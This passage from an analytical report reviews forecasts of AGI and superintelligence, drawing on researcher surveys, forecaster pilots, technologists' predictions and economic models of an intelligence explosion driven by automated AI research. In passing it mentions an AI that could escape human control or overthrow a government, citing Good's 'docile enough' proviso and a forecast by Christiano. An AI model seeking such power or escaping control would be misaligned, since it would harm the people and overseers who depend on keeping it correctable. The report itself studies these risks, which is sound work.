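|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

If the last row came true, AI would be close to LEAP's standard for AGI on text-based work by 2030, twenty years before the LEAP experts' median. It would fall slightly short because LEAP requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, not just the average one. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound. It extrapolates from about a year and a half of progress to the end of the decade, and they see good reasons to doubt that computing power can keep growing at its recent rate.

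Their tasks are also easier for AI than the occupations they come from. The team used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, which excluded purely physical work and other tasks where AI would help little. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Workers, by contrast, spend much of their time finding information, asking colleagues what they meant and fixing files that other people have changed. AI had its highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test left out the physical repairs. Its lowest was 49.8%, in law, where text makes up far more of the job.

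The study does provide evidence against one well-known argument. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and others have argued that errors compound. If a model has the same small chance of going wrong at each step, its success rate should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks would succeed on only 0.6% of tasks with ten times as many steps. Mertens and colleagues found a fall from 60% to about 53% for tasks that take a person ten times as long. When they applied their method to METR's data, which cover mostly programming and research, the decline was four times as steep, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 34%. That is a serious drop, but nowhere near 0.6%, so models must be catching some of their mistakes or making fewer of them than the argument assumes. (The MIT result alone would prove little, because a task that takes a person two days may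 not be long for a model that answers it in 700 words.)

Reliability is still the weakest part of the case that AI can do whole jobs. METR's horizon for the Mythos preview is several times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. In the MIT data, the best models never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes, and Naam's figures for Google and OpenAI are also in minutes. Even 80% is a low standard for most employers. If a job requires getting five tasks in a row right, a worker who is 80% reliable at each one finishes the job only about a third of the time.

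Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work on Tesla's self-driving software, made this point to Patel in October 2025. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and an impressive demonstration may come many such steps before a usable product. Similarly, in the MIT projection, most tasks are near 90% by 2030, but near-perfect performance at the quality of an average worker comes only around 2035.

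Even reliable AI may spread slowly, because firms have to connect it to their records, satisfy regulators and decide whether it is worth the cost. Mertens and colleagues measured what AI can do, not whether anyone would use it. Slow adoption doesn't delay AGI under definitions such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concern feasibility, but it could reduce the revenue that pays for further progress.

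### Whether something essential is missing

The most quoted evidence that present methods are not enough to reach AGI is a survey of AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered current approaches in general, but some press reports narrowed it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76% as a judgment on scaling up large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

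The 76% is probably based on fewer than the 475 people who took part, because AAAI let them choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people. Two-thirds of all participants worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the survey is weak evidence of what staff at the leading companies think.

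The wording also makes the answer hard to turn into a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects someone to have it by 2028, would answer "unlikely", as would one who expects to wait a century. The leading companies also adopt new methods as well as scaling up old ones. They adopted large-scale RL within the past few years, and nobody knows whether AAAI's respondents counted it as a current approach. The 76% is compatible with the 2047 date for HLMI from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and even with much earlier dates.

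Some sceptics name the ability they think is missing, which makes their claims easier to test. LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that larger language models alone would never reach human level (Fortune, 2025). He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change and what its own actions would do to it. The chapter on robots in AAAI's report makes the related argument that a system that only reads text or watches video learns which things tend to go together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for this, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities. The lack of a world model would be a bigger problem for HLMI, which includes wiring a house, than for LEAP's AGI, which covers only desk work.

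Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that they need to be combined with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Many researchers agree that symbolic methods are needed. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. Bengio and colleagues describe similar unevenness in systems that answer expert-level science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

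Karpathy put AGI about a decade away in the same conversation with Patel, partly because models don't learn continually. A new employee improves over several months, but a model's training ends before anyone uses it, and it keeps what it is told only while the text stays in its context window. The blog post *Continual Learning* cites a measure of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues on which AI has made effectively no progress in storing long-term memories. The post concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive until someone solves this problem.

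Keeping better records of earlier work may be enough for many purposes. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, even though it received no new training between moves. A company could give an AI employee similar records of all its past work. It is much less clear whether the AI could learn a profession that way, because a job can take years to master, while a game lasts for a limited number of moves.

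### Tests that AI has since passed

AI has passed many tests that people expected to take decades. In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2050, but by Mollick's count, models had met three of its four conditions by February 2026. One of the three was passing the Winograd schemas, a test of common sense. Language models learned enough common sense from text to pass it, although AAAI's chapter on robots maintains that the common sense an agent needs in the real world can come only from interaction. General-purpose systems also reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, and OpenAI's reasoning models improved from about 26% to 88% on a version of AIME during their RL training.

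These results refute any claim that present methods could never pass those tests. They should also make people more cautious about declaring the next test out of reach. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them.

Benchmark results are weaker evidence that nothing essential is missing. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and companies train hardest on the abilities they care about, so Ord thinks benchmarks represent AI's other abilities less well than they used to. Test questions have also leaked into training data. None of these tests measures learning on the job over several months, so they can't settle whether AI lacks that ability. Sceptics who think continual learning is essential therefore have no reason to change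 their minds because of a mathematics result, but they should be able to say in advance what AI would have to do to prove them wrong.

The case for an early date depends most on the inputs continuing to grow and on present methods lacking nothing essential. It depends less on tests that resemble ordinary jobs, because Kokotajlo and others expect AI to automate AI research first, and programming is the part of the economy that existing tests measure best. Ord bases his case for a slowdown on the inputs, while Naam bases his criticism on the difference between benchmarks and real work. LeCun and Marcus point to missing abilities, and Karpathy points to both missing abilities and poor reliability. If AI can do research without continual learning, it might discover how to add it, and the gap would delay AGI only briefly. But an AI that can't learn from last month's failed experiments may never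 make that discovery.

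## What each group expects to follow AGI

Most AI researchers expect superintelligence to arrive decades after AGI, while some prominent technologists expect it within months. Superforecasters have answered a narrower question, about how much AI will speed up its own development, and they doubt the speed-up will be dramatic before 2029.

### What AI researchers answered

Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and to predict what would happen next. One question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress, including progress in AI, will accelerate, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41% to 60%)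 of being broadly correct.

For two other questions, respondents gave probabilities for two years and thirty years after HLMI.

| Event | Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | Median chance within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress worldwide becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

At least half of the respondents thought superintelligence was more likely than not within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and at least half gave it no more than a 10% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

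The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, even though the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between those surveys. In 2016 the only difference was that respondents gave vastly better AI a 50% chance within thirty years instead of 60%. It seems that ChatGPT and the progress around it changed researchers' minds about when HLMI would arrive much more than about what it would lead to. (People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the medians could hide small changes.)

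The answers imply that superintelligence will arrive around 2070. If its chance rises steadily from 10% two years after HLMI to 60% after thirty, it passes 50% some 22 to 24 years after the 2047 date for HLMI. The 2016 answers imply 2091, thirty years after their HLMI date of 2061. Adding medians doesn't always give the median of the total, so these dates could be off by several years.

The three answers don't quite fit together. If the chance of dramatically faster progress is 20% after two years and 80% after thirty, a steady rise would put it at about 30% after five years, well short of an even chance. The wording probably explains the difference. The argument is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, so a respondent can accept it and still doubt that it will. The answers about two and thirty years are a better guide to what researchers expect, because they are about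 what will happen rather than how good an argument is.

Respondents also thought faster progress was more likely than vastly better AI at both dates, which makes sense if they were considering how many AIs could work at once. HLMI is by definition cheaper than human workers, so companies could put millions of copies to work on research, and progress could accelerate greatly before any copy was vastly better than a person.

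Müller and Bostrom's respondents of 2012 and 2013 also expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level machines. But their starting milestone was easier to reach than HLMI, so they expected AI to improve more in those thirty years than AI Impacts' respondents did.

### What forecasters expect

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey about the first stage of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR measured progress in effective compute.

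The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked the participants to suppose that evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, which suggests that the superforecasters had mainly doubted that AI would soon be so good at research.

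Both groups still thought a threefold speed-up unlikely even if AI beat people at month-long research projects. Under the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought the speed-up more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The deadline makes the question's condition harder to meet than it looks. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If AI progress ran at twice its old pace (METR's later estimate for Anthropic) throughout those two years, it would produce four years' worth of progress, short of the six required. If the pace instead rose evenly from twice to four times the old one, it would average three times and just meet the condition. This treats the two estimates as comparable, although they use different measures and baseline years. Someone who expects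 an explosion to begin in late 2028 could reasonably have given a low probability.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when the groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Most specialists took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided about AGI and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extremes.

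The pilot had 18 participants, so one or two different answers could have changed these medians noticeably. On several questions, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also published the results soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year before its report on Anthropic. The pilot is better evidence of what the groups disagree about than of how likely a speed-up is now.

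The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its larger panel, on the same subject between 20 November and 20 December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the survey as an attempt to get forecasts about the mechanism behind an explosion. Its highlights cover hard programming problems, data centres and technology companies.

The panel was too cautious about programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the experts expected. The advance was small in absolute terms. According to a comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five.

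The panel's economic forecasts describe large but gradual change.

| Forecast by the median expert | Starting point | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million (2025) | $20 million | $32 million |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | |

Value per employee would grow by about 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year in the 2030s. Growth would be unlikely to slow down like this if AI were making technological progress ten times faster. The median expert also gave a 5% chance that three companies with five employees or fewer would each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Superforecasters put the 50% date a year later.

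But central forecasts like these are weak evidence about the chance of an explosion. A panelist could think an explosion 30% likely and still give a modest central figure, because the median would fall within the other 70%. The experts were also far from certain, giving a 25% chance that value per employee would reach $21 million as early as 2026, more than their central forecast for 2030.

### What technologists expect

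Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to Patel, who hosted their conversation in November 2026, Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, but even he is far more confident of an early explosion than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey were. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2029 along that path. The true figure for the group is probably somewhat higher, since people who expect HLMI early may also expect superintelligence to follow it sooner. The researchers were also judging a more extreme system, one vastly better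 than humans rather than just better than every expert. Neither point seems large enough to explain a twentyfold difference. Three years of progress since 2023 may explain more of it.

The AI Futures Project's own view has changed quickly. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* covers the group's update of December 2025, which put superintelligence in 2034, about three years later than before. Kokotajlo's expectation eleven months later was seven years earlier than that. (One date came from the group's model and the other from Kokotajlo himself, so the change in any single person's view may have been smaller.)

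Lifland and colleagues at the project now expect a superhuman AI researcher to be followed very quickly by AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. They think both could well arrive during 2027, which would put them at most about a year apart. One of their methods is a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can sustain the loop.

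METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for their change of mind, and others made similar statements in the same weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for much more and much better evidence.

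Paul Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance by November 2027. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) republishes his November 2026 lectures, in which he argued that AI would probably start to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. That could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. His one-in-three estimate is for AI of that kind, not AI that only does office work well. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi) quotes him describing AI "much better than humans at almost everything".

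Patel has also moved towards an early date. He spent a year and a half arguing that AI is less useful at work than it looks because it cannot learn the way people do. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still defends that point but expects superintelligence by 2030. His idea of superintelligence is less extreme than Christiano's. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes him predicting AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field".

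Most of these changes of mind followed the same METR report, and the people involved belong to a small circle (Cotra and Christiano are married), so the changes are not independent. Mother Jones found that even within that circle, the usual view is that the most extreme dangers are a few years away, not a few months. Research that OpenAI published in November 2026 gives less reason for alarm. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, although its staff found AI help valuable enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day in many cases.

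Others accept METR's finding but think it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's analysis in an earlier post, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people are drawing too much from it, because METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly dispute the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every other field. That step may require data that developers can't collect quickly. METR did not study it, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about it.

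The report seems to be strong evidence only for someone who already thought that automated AI research would lead quickly to everything else. Zvi does think so, but he warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether superintelligence comes, and how fast

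The groups disagree much more about when superintelligence will come than about whether it will, and none of their answers rules it out. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave it a 60% chance within thirty years of HLMI. The remaining 40% covers both the chance that it takes longer and the chance that it never happens. Erdil gives only a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, but he still expects full automation around 2040.

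| Who | What they forecast | Chance | Does it suppose that AGI or HLMI already exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same within 30 years | 60% | Yes |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | Six years of AI progress in two, before 2029 | 8% | No |
| AI specialists in METR's pilot | The same | 20% | No |
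| Erdil | Explosion to AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | About 20% | No |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% | No |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government by November 2027 | One in three | No |

The two groups disagree widely about speed. The researchers' answers imply a wait of more than twenty years after HLMI, while Lifland and colleagues allow about a year between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that dominates top experts. These figures understate the disagreement in one respect, because the researchers' wait starts from a more capable system. HLMI can do every job, including physical ones, whereas a superhuman AI researcher might be good at little besides research.

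In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the disagreement. Tadepalli uses "superintelligence" for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the AI Futures Project counts such AI as AGI in its forecast. A researcher in AI Impacts' survey could agree that this kind of AI will exist by 2028 and still say that vastly better AI is twenty years further off. The survey's respondents estimated how long AI would take to get well beyond human ability, whereas many of the predictions for 2027 are about when AI will pass the best humans.

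## The argument that AGI would produce superintelligence

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

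Good's machine is already a superintelligence in the usual sense, so his argument doesn't explain how AGI would get that far. He also went straight from a machine that could design better machines to an explosion, without asking how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that no explosion need follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of people, chips or data. (Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors at universities.)

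The modern argument starts from a less capable machine, an AI that can replace human AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give one of the most detailed versions. The whole argument, from AGI to superintelligence, needs five claims:

1. AI can do all of the work of AI research.
2. More research labour speeds up progress even if the supply of chips stays fixed.
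3. Good ideas do not get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.
4. Human ability is not close to the highest level possible.
5. Gains in AI research carry over to other fields.

If all five claims are true, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If research needs more chips, or new ideas become harder to find too quickly, superintelligence may still come, but no faster than people can build factories and power stations. If human ability is near a ceiling, or skill at AI research doesn't transfer to other fields, AI may never become vastly better than people at everything.

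### Doing all of the research

Many researchers expect the automation of AI research to begin with programming. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described AI growing from a coding assistant into an independent developer of AI. One said that a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to being very good at AI research. (Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so the other 157 may see it differently.)

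The usual objection is that research taste, the ability to choose good questions, is harder for AI to learn than programming. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a program works, and AI can learn from millions of such results. A researcher may need months to find out whether a question was worth asking, which leaves far fewer examples to learn from. If AI writes all the code but people still have to choose every experiment, the speed of research will depend on how quickly they choose.

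Even a small task that AI can't do may prevent an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the cost of training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Suppose both cost the same at first. Making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which they call a "growth spurt". Early on, a growth spurt would look much like an explosion to outside observers.

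Eth and Davidson reply that human researchers would move to whatever AI does worst. If AI did 95% of the tasks, people could give the remaining 5% about twenty times as much attention as they do now. This would help a lot if the remaining tasks were ordinary work that hadn't been automated yet, but much less if they required research taste. A company can't turn a hundred good programmers into people who know which experiment to run.

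The direct evidence on research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who had AI attempt research on its own four times and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. These results are compatible, since an idea can impress a reader and still fail when someone tries it. A company might make up for poor taste by testing many more ideas, but only if it has enough chips.

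### Research without more chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. If OpenAI suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips, and most would be waiting to run their experiments.

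This also makes it hard to learn from the past, because AI companies gained researchers and chips at the same time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that anyone who explains software progress by the number of researchers may overlook the growth in computing power for experiments. If chips deserve most of the credit, adding researchers alone will achieve much less than the historical record suggests. (This is the same Erdil who debated Kokotajlo.)

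Better algorithms may also require more chips to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. In the extreme case, an improvement helps only when a company trains a bigger model than before, so progress on a fixed supply of chips eventually stops. But the gap may instead have arisen because developers knew more chips were coming and looked for algorithms that would suit them. If so, they would have looked for different algorithms if the supply had been fixed, and the gap is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion.

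Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection that a shortage of chips would limit research. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same hardware. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from test models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AIs doing the research would have plenty of time, so they could check every experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. And some ways of improving AI, such as better prompts or better tools around a model, need little computing power.

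The reply about experiments needing less compute is the most important, but Eth and Davidson themselves point out a weakness in it. As AI improves, experiments on small, old-fashioned models may stop being informative. If researchers always have to experiment near the frontier, and the frontier keeps moving, experiments will never need much less compute.

Nobody has good measurements of how far research labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare what they achieve. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both, although managers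 may not know.

Companies also have to train each new model before it can do any research, and training can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than eight months, however many there are. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is twenty months. Lifland and colleagues added training time to their own model in August 2026 and found that it lowered the chance of a very fast explosion.

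### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Even if AI can do all the research and has enough chips, software improvements tend to get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the number of AI systems doing research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Economists often describe this with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that Erdil and colleagues apply to software:

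growth rate of *S* = constant × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of software, measured by how much research the same chips can do. *E* is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast. If λ is lower, growth less than doubles because some of them get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software doubles, the same number of researchers can make it grow only half as fast.

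If AI does the research, software that is twice as good means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^λ × *S*^(−β), or *S*^(λ−β). Software then grows faster as it gets better if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is greater than 1.

The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and software takes 12 months to double for the first time.

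| | β = 0.5 (ratio 2) | β = 1 (ratio 1) | β = 2 (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.4 times as much | Twice as much | 4 times as much |
| AI researchers available, compared with the last doubling | Twice as many | Twice as many | Twice as many |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
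| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last (1 divided by √2), so infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better just before month 40, but nobody knows whether the formula would hold that long. When β is 2, software improves by the same amount every year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

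Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. For most, they compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they instead used the number of tests its developers ran each day.

| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
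| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | About 0.6–1.1 |

The range for Stockfish comes from its standard error. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers is entirely above 1. Logic solvers are also among the least relevant of the five, because they don't usually rely on the deep learning behind today's leading AI systems. Computer vision does rely on it, and the computer vision estimate implies that an explosion is more likely than not, though far from certain.

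The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. For every kind of software except Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the growth in efficiency, so their estimates depended heavily on their starting assumptions. The choice of method can matter even more. For Stockfish, simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives a ratio of 2.4, which implies an explosion, while a fuller statistical model gives 0.8, which implies that progress would slow down.

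The evidence from the economy as a whole is less favorable. The ratio for American productivity is about 0.25, assuming that adding researchers helps at all. Erdil and colleagues couldn't confirm that assumption from the data, because productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that 66 years of figures were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

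Eth and Davidson adjust these estimates by judgement. They first raise the ratio to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing.

A fixed supply of chips can prevent a software explosion by limiting experiments. If progress depends equally on researchers and experiments, a hundred times as many researchers with no extra experiments achieve only ten times as much, which halves λ. In the case where β is 0.5, λ then equals β, and software doubles every 12 months instead of exploding. But if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs in the same proportion, the number of experiments doubles along with the number of researchers, and the explosion returns. Forecasters who agree on how quickly ideas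 get harder to find can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion will happen, because they disagree about how much computing power experiments will need.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI can fully automate AI research and that people don't intervene. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model its size using the initial speed-up, the ratio, the distance to the limits of software and the extent to which AIs working in parallel duplicate each other's work. They give a chance of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years' worth in that time. These estimates rest on guesses about inputs that nobody has measured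 well.

Progress could still be fast with a ratio below 1. If software took a month to double when AI took over the research, a ratio of 0.7 would produce a roughly thirtyfold improvement within the first year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. The number of chips and staff would probably keep growing too. In Jones's formula, the growth rate of software eventually equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the ratio. If research effort triples every year, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years, a ratio of 0.5 still lets software improve about 1.7-fold a year. That might be enough to reach superintelligence without an explosion.

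### Room above human ability

Eth and Davidson see no reason for progress to stop just above human level. Humans were probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also about as intelligent as anything can be. People's abilities vary widely, and humanity as a whole is still gaining from specialisation and a larger population.

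AI also seems to have plenty of room to learn more efficiently. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, though estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. In early 2025, companies were using close to 10^26 operations, about a hundred times as many, to train their largest models, which were still worse than people at much of what people do. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could learn far more from the same amount of computation. This is evidence that software can improve, but it doesn't show how much more capable AI would become.

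François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, raised a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence depends on the environment as well as the brain. People are clever because they have language, schools, tools, books and other people to learn from. A better brain in the same environment may achieve little more, just as people with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve exceptionally hard problems. On this view, an AI's surroundings would soon limit what it gained from a better design.

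Chollet is probably right that a single brilliant machine couldn't do much by itself, but a company could run millions of copies of an AGI. The copies could share their discoveries, write tools for each other and train their successors, and so improve much of their environment as well as themselves. Chollet's argument is stronger for the parts of the environment that copies can't improve quickly, such as telescopes, clinical trials and chip factories.

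He also argues that science already improves itself, since scientists invent better tools for science, yet it progresses at a steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. In effect, he is claiming that β is high. If he is right, the estimates above 1 for software are misleading or atypical. Field and colleagues count him among the critics who think basic constraints or diminishing returns would prevent an explosion.

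Chess shows that human ability isn't always the limit for AI. Programs passed the best human players decades ago, and Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. But chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself without needing any information from the outside world. The limits are harder to determine in a field like medicine, where even a perfect reasoner has to wait to see whether the patient recovers.

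### From AI research to other fields

An intelligence explosion could produce an AI with very uneven abilities, because AI only has to get better at improving AI to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near future. Mathematics, programming and some parts of chemistry might then advance very quickly while AI improves slowly at messier work.

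A lack of data is the most likely cause of such a gap. AI can create its own practice problems in algorithm design, because a computer can often check whether an algorithm runs faster, but it can't create a record of how thousands of companies handled difficult mergers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, AI researchers may run out of useful data even in their own field.

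Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think new inventions become useful only after people have built products, tested them in real conditions and changed their own ways of working, which usually takes decades. Engineers had impressive prototypes of self-driving cars, for example, long before the cars could carry passengers without a driver, and much of the remaining improvement depended on driving on real roads. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and customers won't let developers test AI freely, so it can't quickly gain the experience it would need to outperform people.

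Slow adoption would delay the economic effects of superintelligence more than superintelligence itself. The objection about testing is more serious because it concerns what AI can learn. An AI that has never managed a hospital may be bad at managing hospitals no matter how good it is at designing neural networks.

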